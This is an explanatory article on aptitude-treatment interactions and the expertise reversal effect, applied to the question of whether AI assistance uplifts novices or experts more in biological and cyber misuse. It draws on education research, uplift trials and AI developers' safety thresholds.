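# Aptitude-treatment interactions, the expertise reversal effect and who gains from AI assistance

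## What it means for help to work differently for novices and experts

An aptitude-treatment interaction occurs when the effect of a treatment depends on who receives it. A treatment is whatever an experimenter gives one group and not another, such as a teaching method, a film or access to an AI model. An aptitude is any measured characteristic that predicts how well a person does under a given treatment. Education researchers have looked for such interactions since the 1950s, mostly to decide which pupils should get which kind of teaching. The same question now arises about AI misuse. If an AI model helps people do harmful things, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, does it add more to a novice's abilities or an expert's?

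Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, distinguishes between helping novices and replacing experts in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers AI systems that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapons. The second covers systems that can substitute for scarce world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred people who might otherwise be able to help. At the first threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against misuse by individuals and small teams, and against opportunistic theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. At the second, the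 safeguards should also protect against groups with ample money and staff.

OpenAI also ties its safeguards to thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For biology and chemistry, the threshold concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, according to the wording reproduced in the online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. This means help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered to anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The threshold may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). For computer attacks, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists both lower barriers to entry for malicious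 actors and greater impact from their operations as routes to harm. Similarly, *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that AI agents open biological design tools to a wider range of people and let expert users try out far more designs than before.

Whether novices or experts gain more from AI assistance affects which safeguards are most useful. If novices gain most, the danger comes from the many people who lack only knowledge, and filters on public AI products address it fairly directly. If experts gain most, filters may miss much of the danger, because experts can ask narrow questions that look like ordinary research and are the most likely to hold the exemptions that Anthropic grants to trusted users.

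The difference between novices and experts also affects whom to test. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for testing experts because people who already know what to ask, and can judge the answers, will be able to use a model's new abilities before novices can. A trial that recruits only novices would then detect the danger late, and a developer that relied on such trials could keep releasing stronger models until some novice succeeded. One commenter objected that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wants to kill on a massive scale, that makes 300 people among 300 million Americans but 0.2 among 200,000 holders of biology doctorates. An expert's attempt would then have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice's for the two groups to pose equal risk. The writer replied that each expert attempt would do more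 damage, and that experts with bad intent have existed: people with graduate degrees led the biological programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

Neither side can settle that exchange without knowing how much a model adds for novices and for experts. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of scientists using Claude for risky biological research, which Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. The cases show that trained people use AI for such work, but not how much it added to what they could already do. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, observe in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that many researchers and policymakers concentrate on non-experts. They warn their colleagues against relying on inexperience in the laboratory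 as a protection.

### Cronbach's two disciplines

The American educational psychologist Lee J. Cronbach set out the classic programme for studying such differences in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1957), his presidential address to the American Psychological Association. He complained that psychology had split into two camps, each of which disregarded what the other studied.

Experimental psychologists varied conditions to learn whether one treatment worked better than another on average, and differences among the people within a group only blurred the comparison. Cronbach wrote that they cast individual variation into an "outer darkness known as 'error variance'", the part of the results that an experimenter treats as noise. They worked to reduce this variance, for instance by using animals with controlled heredity or by choosing human subjects from a narrow subculture.

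Correlational psychologists, including the designers of intelligence and aptitude tests, instead studied how people differ and used those differences to predict who would do well in a college or a job. Their method required every person to receive the same treatment, so differences between treatments counted as noise.

The split produced contradictory advice in applied work. Engineering psychologists looked for the one best task design for everybody, while personnel psychologists took the task as fixed and selected the people who suited it. Cronbach thought each could undo the other's work. For example, if a display is redesigned so that short-sighted workers can read it as well as anyone else, an employer has no reason to test eyesight. He wanted a joint discipline to study people and treatments together, and above all the interactions between them, which neither camp had examined.

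### Payoff lines

The main practical idea in the address is a graph, which Cronbach condensed from a book he had just written with Goldine Gleser on how institutions should use tests to make decisions. The horizontal axis shows aptitude and the vertical axis shows outcome. Each treatment has its own line, which Cronbach called a payoff function, giving the expected outcome at each level of aptitude. An experimenter who compares averages looks only at the height of the lines, while a tester looks only at the slope of one line, since a steep slope means that the test predicts the outcome well.

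Suppose the lines relating test score to outcome rise steeply for both treatments A and B, and A's line is always higher. The test is a valid predictor, because people with high scores do better under either treatment, but it is useless for choosing a treatment, since everyone should get A. It helps with that choice only when the lines cross, so that A is better for people on one side of the crossing point and B for people on the other. Cronbach added that giving everyone the treatment with the best average can still be a mistake, because assigning some people to each treatment may yield more in total. He suspected that general intelligence tests were a poor guide to whether a pupil should follow a college-preparatory course, because they predict success in every subject and so are little help in matching pupils to courses.

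Shavelson (2009), in *Lee J. Cronbach*, a memoir by one of Cronbach's former doctoral students, turns the picture into a rule for assigning people to treatments. The evaluator fits a line to the results of each treatment and estimates the uncertainty in the difference between the lines. Where one treatment is reliably better, people receive that one. In the middle region, where the data don't show which is better, they can receive either, perhaps the cheaper.

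All this assumes that crossing lines exist. As an illustration Cronbach cited a study by Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna. Böhm showed groups of children a sound film about a small boy and his toy elephant at the zoo, while matched groups of the same age read the text of the soundtrack word for word. Average comprehension was about the same either way, so an experimenter who compared averages would have concluded that the choice of medium made no difference. A general mental test, however, correlated .77 on average with how much children learned from the film and only .30 with how much they learned from the text, and the difference held at every age. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.)

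If the scores were about equally spread out in the two conditions, these figures imply that the lines crossed near the middle. A child one standard deviation above average on the mental test would be expected to score 0.77 standard deviations above average after the film and 0.30 after the text, an advantage of 0.47 for the film. The text would have the same advantage for a child one standard deviation below average. This is perhaps surprising, since one might expect weaker pupils to find a film easier, and Cronbach did not explain it. He also gave no sample size and took the correlations from a personal communication, so the study is more useful as an illustration of an interaction than as evidence about films.

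### The gain at each level of aptitude

Researchers now usually express the same idea as a regression equation, a formula fitted to data that predicts an outcome from several variables:

outcome = b₀ + b₁ · treatment + b₂ · aptitude + b₃ · (treatment × aptitude)

Here "treatment" equals 1 for people who get the help and 0 for people who do not. For someone without help, both terms that contain the treatment vanish and the prediction is b₀ + b₂ · aptitude. For someone with help it is b₀ + b₁ + (b₂ + b₃) · aptitude. Subtracting the one from the other leaves the gain from help for a person of a given aptitude:

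gain = b₁ + b₃ · aptitude

The coefficient b₂, which measures how strongly aptitude predicts the outcome without help, has dropped out, so it has no bearing on who gains more. This is the algebraic form of Cronbach's point about the valid but useless predictor. The coefficient b₃ is the interaction. When it is zero, the lines are parallel and everyone gains b₁. The gain shrinks as aptitude rises if b₃ is negative and grows if it is positive. The coefficient b₁ is the gain for a person with an aptitude score of zero, who may not exist, so it is not necessarily the average effect.

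As an invented example, suppose aptitude is measured by a test of prior skill that runs from 0 to 10, on which a novice scores 2 and an expert 8. Suppose also that without AI, people score 20 + 6 · aptitude on a task marked out of 100. The novice then gets 32 and the expert 68, a gap of 36 points. Access to an AI model could change these scores in three ways.

| Pattern | Gain formula | Novice's gain | Expert's gain | Novice's score with AI | Expert's score with AI | Gap with AI |
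|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling | 25 − 2 · aptitude | 25 − 4 = 21 | 25 − 16 = 9 | 53 | 77 | 24 |
| Amplifying | 1 + 1.5 · aptitude | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 36 | 81 | 45 |
| Reversal | 18 − 3 · aptitude | 18 − 6 = 12 | 18 − 24 = −6 | 44 | 62 | 18 |

In levelling, less skilled people gain more from help than more skilled people do, so the gap between them narrows. In amplifying, more skilled people gain more, so the gap widens. In reversal, help that benefits novices makes experts perform worse. Reversal also narrows the gap, and can narrow it more than levelling does, so if a study reports only that AI brought novices and experts closer together, readers can't tell whether the experts gained or lost.

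The reversal case also supports Cronbach's warning about averages. With equal numbers of novices and experts, the average score is 50 if nobody uses AI and 53 if everybody does. An experimenter who compared only these averages would recommend AI for everyone, but the average rises to 56 if only the novices use it.

Statisticians call an interaction ordinal when one treatment is better for everyone, by differing amounts, and disordinal when the lines cross within the range of the test, so that the treatment is better for some people and worse for others. The levelling and amplifying examples are ordinal and the reversal example is disordinal. The lines cross where the gain is zero, at an aptitude of −b₁/b₃. In the reversal example this is 18/3 = 6, which is within the range of the test, and in the levelling example it is 12.5, which is outside it.

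Smith and Sechrest (1991), in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions*, a paper on matching patients to psychotherapies, argue that a statistically significant ordinal interaction is as dependable as a crossing, contrary to the common view. For a teacher choosing between methods, a crossing still matters more, because without one everyone should get the same method. For someone worried about misuse, the capability each group ends up with matters most, so an ordinal interaction in which experts gain 13 points and novices 4 is as important as any crossing.

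Smith and Sechrest also show how easily a researcher can mistake one pattern for another. In their example, two therapies work equally well when therapists have two years' experience, but one works better when they have four. The interaction looks ordinal, but the lines cross if they are extended back to therapists with no experience, whom the imagined study left out. Researchers can also miss a crossing at the upper end of the range. If a researcher testing the reversal example recruited nobody with a skill score above 5, every participant would appear to gain, by 12 points at a score of 2 and by 3 points at a score of 5, and the result would look like levelling.

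They also point out that testing for an interaction requires at least four data points: two treatments, each at two levels of aptitude. A trial that gives AI to some novices and not to others provides only two. It can show that novices gain, but they gain in all three rows of the table, so that result can't distinguish between the rows.

### Who counts as a novice, and what counts as a gain

Cronbach's aptitudes included general mental ability and personality. The later research on expertise, and most of the AI trials, concern a narrower aptitude, prior knowledge, which is what a person already knows or can do in the subject of a task before the treatment begins. Novices have little of it and experts have a lot, but definitions of a novice vary considerably. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial of AI help with biology tasks done on a computer, defines novices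 as people with little to no experience of conducting complex biological experiments. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, used people with no experience in a biology laboratory. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, which could include a graduate in the subject. A trial of complete beginners therefore measures the gain at a lower level of prior knowledge than OpenAI's threshold describes, and the two gains will differ unless the interaction between prior knowledge and AI help is zero.

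Uplift is the usual word in AI safety for the improvement in performance that access to an AI model gives over a stated alternative, most often the internet. In the laboratory pilot, for example, one group had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other had only the internet. The thresholds use older baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and for its specialist threshold Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. In the regression, changing the baseline changes what a treatment value of 0 stands for, so it can change both b₁ and b₃.

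The gain from AI assistance also need not change steadily with expertise. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of how AI could contribute to biological threats, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) suggest, as a possibility rather than a measured result, that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. They expect specialists in the field to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. If so, the gain might rise from novices to partly trained people and then fall again. A study comparing only beginners and specialists would miss the peak, and could even find no interaction if the two groups gained equally. Chan and colleagues ask researchers to report uplift separately for each level of expertise. They add that a well-resourced group may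 gain less in relative terms, while even a modest improvement matters more in absolute terms.

Researchers disagree about who will gain most from AI help. Those who start from cognitive load theory, an account of how the limits of working memory constrain learning, expect novices to gain most and experts to gain little or even do worse. Others expect experts to gain most, because it takes knowledge to ask a model the right question and to notice when its answer is wrong. Cronbach came to a more sceptical view, according to Shavelson. After years of searching for interactions, he concluded that such patterns depend so heavily on their setting that a result from one place and time is a poor guide to the next.

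## The case that novices gain most and experts can be hindered

The expertise reversal effect is the finding that instructional guidance useful to novices stops helping, or does harm, as they learn more about a subject. Australian educational psychologists, including Slava Kalyuga, Paul Ayres, Paul Chandler and John Sweller, have studied it since the mid-1990s. Their work gives the clearest reason in education research to expect AI to add more to a novice's abilities than to an expert's.

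Earlier researchers had seen a similar pattern. In 1976 the psychologist Sigmund Tobias reviewed experiments on programmed instruction, which leads learners through material in a fixed order and gives them feedback. Learners did better with this support than with less structured reading when the subject was unfamiliar, but there was no significant difference when it was familiar. In a 2007 review of the field, *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, Kalyuga adds that interactions with prior knowledge were easier to study and more convincing than interactions with vaguer aptitudes, though Cronbach and Richard Snow reported something similar for general ability in their 1977 handbook. The Australian group contributed an explanation and a set of experiments designed to test it.

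### How guidance stands in for knowledge

The explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which Sweller developed from the 1980s onwards. Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about and can process only a few unfamiliar items at a time. Long-term memory has no practical limit and stores knowledge as schemas, organised structures that let a person treat many items as one. In *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, Kalyuga gives the example of someone who finds 25 × 25 × 4 much easier to work out because they already know that 25 × 4 is 100.

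People also use schemas to decide what to do next. An experienced electrician looking at a faulty circuit recognises the type of problem and recalls how to deal with it. A beginner without a schema has to search for a solution by trying something, checking whether it worked and trying something else. Searching takes up so much working memory that the beginner may learn very little, whether or not they finish the task.

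Guidance can substitute for the schema a beginner lacks. If an instructor tells the beginner exactly which steps to take and why, the beginner can use working memory to understand the steps instead of searching for them. The electrician gains nothing from the same instructions but still has to read them, compare them with what he or she already knows and reconcile any differences, which uses working memory needed for the task.

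Guidance therefore has a benefit and a cost:

gain from guidance = effort of searching that it saves − effort of processing it

Guidance saves learners less effort as their own schemas take over, but processing it still takes effort. The gain from guidance therefore falls as knowledge grows (b₃ is negative in the regression equation) and becomes negative once the guidance takes more effort to process than it saves. Experts who can skip the guidance avoid most of that effort, so the theory implies real harm mainly where skipping is difficult. Kalyuga likewise writes that guidance may interfere with experts' learning, especially if they cannot ignore it.

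In cognitive load theory, intrinsic load is the effort a task inherently requires, and extraneous load is the effort that poor design adds. Working through the same explanation can be intrinsic load for a novice, who is learning the subject from it, and extraneous load for an expert, whom it distracts.

### Worked examples, integrated diagrams and added explanations

A worked example shows a problem and every step of its solution. Novices usually learn more by studying worked examples than by trying to solve equivalent problems unaided, which researchers call the worked-example effect. The advantage disappears or reverses for people who already know the procedure. In one experiment that Kalyuga reviews, he and Sweller gave 42 high school students a pretest on coordinate geometry and divided them at the median score. The less knowledgeable half learned much more from worked examples, and the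 more knowledgeable half did somewhat better by solving problems.

Diagrams show the same change. Learners who need both a diagram and a separate block of text have to hold one in mind while searching the other. This is the split-attention effect, and designers can reduce it by printing each piece of text next to the part of the diagram it explains. When the diagram is intelligible alone, though, learners do better without the text, because they no longer process the same information twice. Researchers call this the redundancy effect. Whether a diagram is intelligible alone depends on the learner, so text that a beginner needs becomes redundant for someone who can read the diagram. In expertise reversal, the information repeats what the learner already knows, whereas in ordinary redundancy it repeats another source on the page.

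Added explanations can also help novices and hinder more expert readers. Alexander Yeung and colleagues compared texts that printed the definition of each difficult word directly above it with texts that had a glossary at the end. Fifth-grade pupils understood more with the definitions in the text, while university students understood more with the glossary. The time the students spent on the definitions supported the idea that the better readers were processing information they did not need.

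The table gives results from Kalyuga's review. An effect size is the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. A positive number means people did better with more guidance.

| More guidance | Less guidance | Effect for novices | Effect for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedded in wiring diagrams (fault-finding test) | Diagrams only | +1.89 | −0.88 |
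| Narrated explanation of animated engineering diagrams | Diagrams only | +1.18 | −0.62 |
| Worked examples of programs for relay circuits | Solving problems | +0.90 | +0.23 |
| Worked examples of switching equations | Exploring with an on-screen template | +0.69 | −0.33 |
| Worked examples in coordinate geometry | Solving problems | +1.20 | −0.36 |
| Definitions within the text (Yeung's 1999 replication) | Glossary at the end | +1.08 | −0.79 |
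| Animated simulation of a pump | Labelled static diagram | +0.92 | +0.41 |

### Following the same learners as they gained experience

Most researchers compare novices with a separate group of experts, so differences other than knowledge, such as age or ability, could produce the result. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller reduced this problem by training novices until they became relatively expert. They taught technical trade apprentices a narrow class of tasks over several weeks and gave everyone identical intensive training between the experimental stages. At each stage they compared two forms of instruction, tested performance and asked the apprentices how difficult the material was.

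In the first of these studies, published in 1998, the apprentices learned to read electrical wiring diagrams. Beginners learned best when the explanations were embedded in the diagram, with very large advantages of 1.67 standard deviations on a test of operation and troubleshooting and 1.89 on a fault-finding test. The advantage shrank after training, and after further training the apprentices who saw only the diagram did better, by 0.44 and 0.88 standard deviations on the same two tests. They also rated their materials as easier to process.

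A 2000 study of animated mechanical engineering diagrams with spoken explanations also found a reversal. In 2001 the group tested worked examples with trainees who wrote programs for relay circuits. The advantage of worked examples fell from 0.90 at the start to 0.23 after training. In a second experiment, with trainees who already had some familiarity with the task, worked examples and problem solving were about equally good at the start, but problem solving was ahead by 0.75 after training.

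These experiments are the best for showing that the change comes from learning, since every participant received the same training. They are also small, with between 17 and 38 people in each comparison in Kalyuga's table. In the 1998 and 2000 studies, the number of people differs between the novice and expert stages, so the two stages did not include exactly the same people. As a rule of thumb, the standard error of an effect size (its typical error from chance alone) is 2/√N when N people are divided into two equal groups. For the 30 people at the expert stage of the 1998 study, this is about 0.37. The fault-finding reversal of 0.88 is more than twice that and is unlikely to be due to chance, but the reversal of 0.44 on the other test could easily be.

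The task areas were also narrow, because the researchers needed people to improve noticeably within weeks. Someone who has spent several sessions on one kind of relay circuit is an expert only in a limited sense.

### Shakespeare with and without notes

Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler (2009), in *Expertise reversal effect in using explanatory notes for readers of Shakespearean text*, recruited 22 experts and 20 novices. The experts were professional actors, directors, teachers and academics in Australia and the United Kingdom who were performing, teaching or writing about Shakespeare at the time and had recently worked with *Othello*. The novices were Year 10 students at a Sydney high school who did not know the play. On an eight-question pretest, the experts averaged 7.36 and the students 2.20.

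All participants read the speech in which Othello deliberates over killing his wife, Desdemona. Half of each group read only Shakespeare's text, and the other half also had a modern English explanation beneath every line. After seven minutes, enough time to read the speech at least twice, they answered ten short questions. Seven were about details, such as how Othello describes Desdemona's skin, and three were about the meaning of the whole passage. Participants also rated the difficulty of the material from 1 (extremely easy) to 9 (extremely difficult).

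| Measure | Students with notes | Students without notes | Experts with notes | Experts without notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail questions (out of 10) | 5.50 | 3.20 | 6.00 | 8.36 |
| Whole-passage questions (out of 12) | 5.40 | 3.40 | 4.91 | 9.55 |
| Rated difficulty (1 to 9) | 3.70 | 5.40 | 6.55 | 1.73 |

All these differences between people with and without notes were statistically significant. If the two scores are added, the notes raised the students from 6.60 to 10.90 out of 22 and lowered the experts from 17.91 to 10.91. The notes almost entirely closed a gap of more than 11 points between the groups, and the experts' losses account for 7 of those points.

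Afterwards the researchers asked the experts what they had been thinking. All 11 who read the plain text described analysing it, for instance by decoding metaphors or relating lines to the character's intentions. Of the 11 who read the notes, seven said they had compared the explanations with their own understanding, and seven said the notes had broken their concentration or made them lose their place. One, who knew the speech almost by heart, complained that the notes were "interrupting the flow of my reading". Only one found the notes useful. These reports fit the mechanism Kalyuga proposes, because the experts spent effort checking information they didn't need.

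The size of the loss is harder to explain. The effects for experts are equivalent to about −1.7 and −2.9 standard deviations, far larger than in most other studies. Oddly, professionals who had just worked on *Othello* scored below Year 10 students on whole-passage questions. Even more oddly, they rated the speech with notes as harder (6.55) than students rated it without notes (5.40). The rating may have captured annoyance as well as mental effort, and annoyed people may also write shorter answers.

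Oksa and colleagues also made the notes hard to skip. They placed them directly under each line, removed the verse numbers and tried to keep novices from immediately recognising the explanations as a separate text. The experiment therefore shows that help can harm experts when it is hard to skip, not that help harms them in general. Oksa and colleagues suggest that readers with intermediate knowledge might do best with notes they can call up when they want them.

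Notes also helped novices in a further experiment with 20 other Year 10 students and a speech from *Romeo and Juliet*. Students with notes scored 4.80 out of 13 on detail questions, compared with 2.90 for those without, and 3.80 out of 16 on whole-passage questions, compared with 2.00. No experts took part, so the evidence for the reversal comes from the 22 people in the *Othello* experiment.

### Texts that explain less

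Before Kalyuga's training studies, Danielle McNamara and colleagues had found a reversal in reading, which they explained differently. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996) they rewrote a biology text to vary its coherence, meaning how explicitly it connects its ideas. A writer can make a text more coherent by defining unfamiliar words, clarifying what each pronoun refers to, stating the theme and adding background information. Readers of the least coherent version had to supply these connections themselves.

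In the first experiment, junior high school students understood more from coherent and explanatory versions of a text. The second experiment used four versions and also measured readers' prior knowledge of the subject. Readers with little knowledge did better with the most coherent text, while readers with more knowledge did better with the least coherent one. This reversal appeared on questions that required problem solving or inference. Both groups did better with the coherent text on questions that asked them to reproduce what it said. Kalyuga could not calculate effect sizes from the published data, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the interaction than for its size.

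McNamara and colleagues thought that knowledgeable readers learned more from the sparse text because it made them work. They conclude, in a passage quoted in Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022), that overly explicit writing "prevents the audience from actively processing what we have to say". Cognitive load theory instead holds that extra effort hinders experts, so the two accounts differ on how hard experts will find a text with few explanations. Kalyuga points out that in similar studies experts reported lower mental load with minimal text, which supports his own account. But the ratings are not conclusive, because a reader can find a text easy and still draw more inferences from it.

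If McNamara is right, experts lose by having AI do the thinking for them, and the loss should appear mainly in what they understand afterwards. If Kalyuga is right, the loss comes from the effort of processing the AI's help, and it could appear while they are still doing the task.

### Full and partial reversals

A full reversal requires that novices do significantly better with guidance and experts do significantly better without it. In a partial reversal, the interaction is significant but one of the two groups shows no reliable difference. Partial reversals are more common. The pump simulation in the table helped students who knew little by 0.92 standard deviations and those who knew more by 0.41. Because both groups benefited, the interaction was ordinal and not a reversal.

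Kalyuga accepts that a full reversal often does not appear in real settings, especially when novices and experts do not differ by much. He also warns that the name can be misread. Experts usually still outperform novices under every condition, and the reversal is in which method suits each group better.

Harder tasks can remove the reversal. In a study of chemistry software for middle-school students, Hyunjeong Lee and colleagues added pictures, such as burners for temperature, to a simulation that otherwise showed only words and numbers. When the simulation varied two properties of a gas at a time, the pictures helped students with little science knowledge by 1.60 standard deviations and set back those with more by 1.39. When it varied three, the pictures helped both groups. The more knowledgeable students no longer had working memory to spare, so they needed the pictures too.

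The best available estimate of the average effect comes from a 2025 meta-analysis by Leonard Tetzlaff and colleagues in *Learning and Instruction*, which pooled 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a post for teachers, reports the main results. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with high support than with low support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with more prior knowledge did worse with high support, by 0.428.

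Both effects are medium-sized by the usual conventions. They imply that giving support to novices helps slightly more than withdrawing it from experts. If, for example, novices are at −1 and experts at +1 on a scale of prior knowledge, then b₁ = (0.505 − 0.428)/2 ≈ 0.04 and b₃ = (−0.428 − 0.505)/2 ≈ −0.47. The lines cross near the middle of this scale, at about 0.08, where the gain from support is zero. An average over equal numbers of novices and experts would therefore show almost no effect.

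The effect varied in size with the learners and the subject. It was strongest in higher education, though there are few studies in primary schools, and weaker in languages and the humanities. The Shakespeare study, with its very large reversal, is therefore unusual. Most of the people biosecurity and computer security researchers worry about are adults doing technical tasks, where the effect has been largest.

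### Doubts about the evidence

Publication bias could inflate both of these averages. Striking interactions are easier to publish than null results, and small samples will sometimes produce them by chance. Suppose that guidance helps novices and makes no difference to experts. Some experiments will find by chance that experts did worse with it, and these are the most likely to yield a significant interaction. If journals favour them, the published average for experts will be negative even though the true effect is zero.

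Kalyuga's review gives figures for both novices and experts in 48 comparisons, and in 40 of these the experts did worse with more guidance. But he was reviewing findings associated with the expertise reversal effect, so the count may partly reflect how the findings were selected and is a poor guide to how often a new experiment would find a reversal. The estimate for novices is safer than the one for experts, because researchers had shown that worked examples help beginners before anyone was looking for a reversal.

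Studies use the word "expert" loosely. Kalyuga defines expertise as the ability to perform fluently in a specific class of tasks, and notes that by this standard even preschool children could be experts at paper folding. In one experiment the same primary school pupils served as novices at reading a bus timetable and, two weeks later, as relative experts. Other researchers split a class at its median score, so an "expert" is a student in the upper half. These definitions do not undermine the effect, since the theory concerns knowledge of a particular task, but they make it risky to apply the average for "experts" to people with ten years of laboratory experience.

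The label "novice" can be just as flexible. Tina Seufert divided students into three levels of prior knowledge and tested whether hints helped them connect a scientific text with its pictures. The lowest group lacked the basic concepts and could not use the hints at all. When Kalyuga summarised the study, he counted the middle group as the novices, and the hints helped that group by about one standard deviation. His reasoning is sensible, but his review therefore lists a large gain for novices from an experiment in which the students who knew least did not benefit.

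Comparisons between different groups of people also mix knowledge with other traits. Yeung's university students were older than his fifth-graders as well as better informed, and some researchers measured knowledge and intelligence together. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) reports an experiment that avoided this problem by randomly assigning 93 students to be made novices or "experts". The reversal appeared for transfer to new problems but not for retention.

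It is also not always obvious which version of a lesson gives more guidance. In the pump study, animation gave more support and helped those who knew least. In Kalyuga's own study of graph transformations, university students with little knowledge did better with static diagrams, by 0.82 standard deviations, and those with more knowledge did better with animation. Kalyuga explains that the pump animation contained extra information, while both versions of the graph lesson contained the same information, and that beginners find a continuous animation hard to follow. This may well be right, but a theory that can explain either result is less useful for prediction.

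Motivation may also explain some of what cognitive load theorists attribute to working memory. Learning and the Brain describes an explanation based on self-determination theory, which holds that people are motivated when they feel competent, connected to others and in control of what they do. Support makes a novice feel more competent but may make an expert feel less in control.

Matthias Nückles and colleagues have some evidence for this. They asked university students to write a journal entry after each weekly psychology seminar, and gave half of them prompts suggesting how to reflect on the material. The prompted students learned more in the first half of the term but had lost the advantage by the end (summaries of the study differ on whether they were level with the others or behind). They were also less motivated and put in less effort. In a follow-up, the researchers withdrew each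 prompt once a student was using the strategy well, and these students did better than those who kept all the prompts. Either overload or boredom could produce this pattern, and Kalyuga himself allows that overload can reduce motivation.

### What the view predicts for AI help

An AI model can give a novice almost all the help that came from the guidance in these experiments. It can set out a procedure step by step, explain unfamiliar terms and suggest what to try when something goes wrong. If assistance with a task works as guidance does in learning, novices should gain a great deal, because without help they would search by trial and error. Experts should gain little, because they already know what to do. They could even do worse if they spend time reading explanations of familiar steps and checking them against their own understanding, as the Shakespeare readers did.

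The prediction that AI assistance harms experts is weaker than the prediction that it helps novices. The experiments found the clearest harm where experts could not avoid the guidance, but nobody has to ask a chatbot about something they already know. An expert can also ask a narrow question and request a short answer. Harm is more plausible when the help arrives unasked, as when a program inserts suggestions while a person types, or when an employer requires staff to use it. If the harm comes from reduced motivation, an expert who chooses to consult a model may not be harmed.

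On this view, the gain also depends on how much a person knows about the particular task, which may not match their qualifications. A virologist with a doctorate may be an expert at growing cells but a novice at writing software to analyse genetic sequences, and should gain roughly as much as other novices from help with the software. If a task is hard enough to overload even a specialist, as the three-property gas simulation overloaded the more knowledgeable students, the specialist should gain from help too. Anthropic's threshold for replacing world-leading specialists concerns tasks of this kind, so the expertise reversal effect gives little reason to think that AI would not uplift experts there.

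Seufert's results for the least knowledgeable students suggest that complete beginners do not always gain the most. People cannot use an explanation as a substitute for knowledge if they do not understand it. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' suggestion that people with some university training in biology may gain more than those with none.

For misuse, this view implies that on tasks experts can already do, AI adds most to the abilities of people who know the basics but not the procedure. A trial would count against the view if experts gained at least as much as these people on such tasks, and the scale left both groups room to improve.

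## The case that experts gain most

People who expect experts to gain most from AI point out that its help depends on what a person asks and that some of its answers are wrong, whereas researchers in the cognitive load experiments chose the guidance in advance and made sure it was correct. They add that many tasks fail if a single step fails, so help is worth most to someone who can already do nearly everything else.

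### Asking, checking and acting

Experts who get stuck can usually describe the problem and the details that matter, whereas beginners may not know which details matter or that anything has gone wrong. In 2025 the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and others with only the internet. AI access did not significantly raise success rates. The biosecurity writer who argued on the Effective Altruism Forum for testing experts points out that 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image. They had received four hours of training and could have shown a model a photograph of their work.

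An expert is also more likely to notice a wrong answer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set, a step that participants could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who reached this step as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and the notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four others used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have completed the task, 12 did. The models had often given incorrect advice, and they performed badly on poorly written questions. A specialist would probably have caught some of these mistakes, but no specialists took part, so the trial can't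 show how many.

A correct answer is useful only to someone who can act on it. Chan and colleagues write that AI gives non-experts easier access to biological information, but that a lack of tacit knowledge, or know-how gained through practice, still holds them back. Experienced people already have that know-how.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, distinguish two kinds of skill that these arguments tend to treat as one. In their economic model, tools that enhance thinking substitute for skill in carrying out a task, which favours people who lack that skill. They may or may not complement judgment, such as recognising an opportunity to improve a process. The case that experts gain most therefore depends on judgment remaining scarce after everyone has the tool.

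The knowledge needed to question a model and check its answers is also a reason to expect people with intermediate expertise to gain most, as Chan and colleagues suggest. As a crude illustration, suppose a person knows a share k of a subject, can use a model's answer with probability k, and needs it with probability 1 − k. The gain is then proportional to k(1 − k), which is zero for someone who knows nothing or everything and highest when k is one half. Chan and colleagues add that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines. Such experts have the general knowledge to judge an answer and lack only the specific knowledge it supplies.

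### Tasks with many steps

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model of production in which the failure of any one step ruins the whole. He named it the O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The economist David Autor applies the model to automation in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research. He argues that when machines make some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

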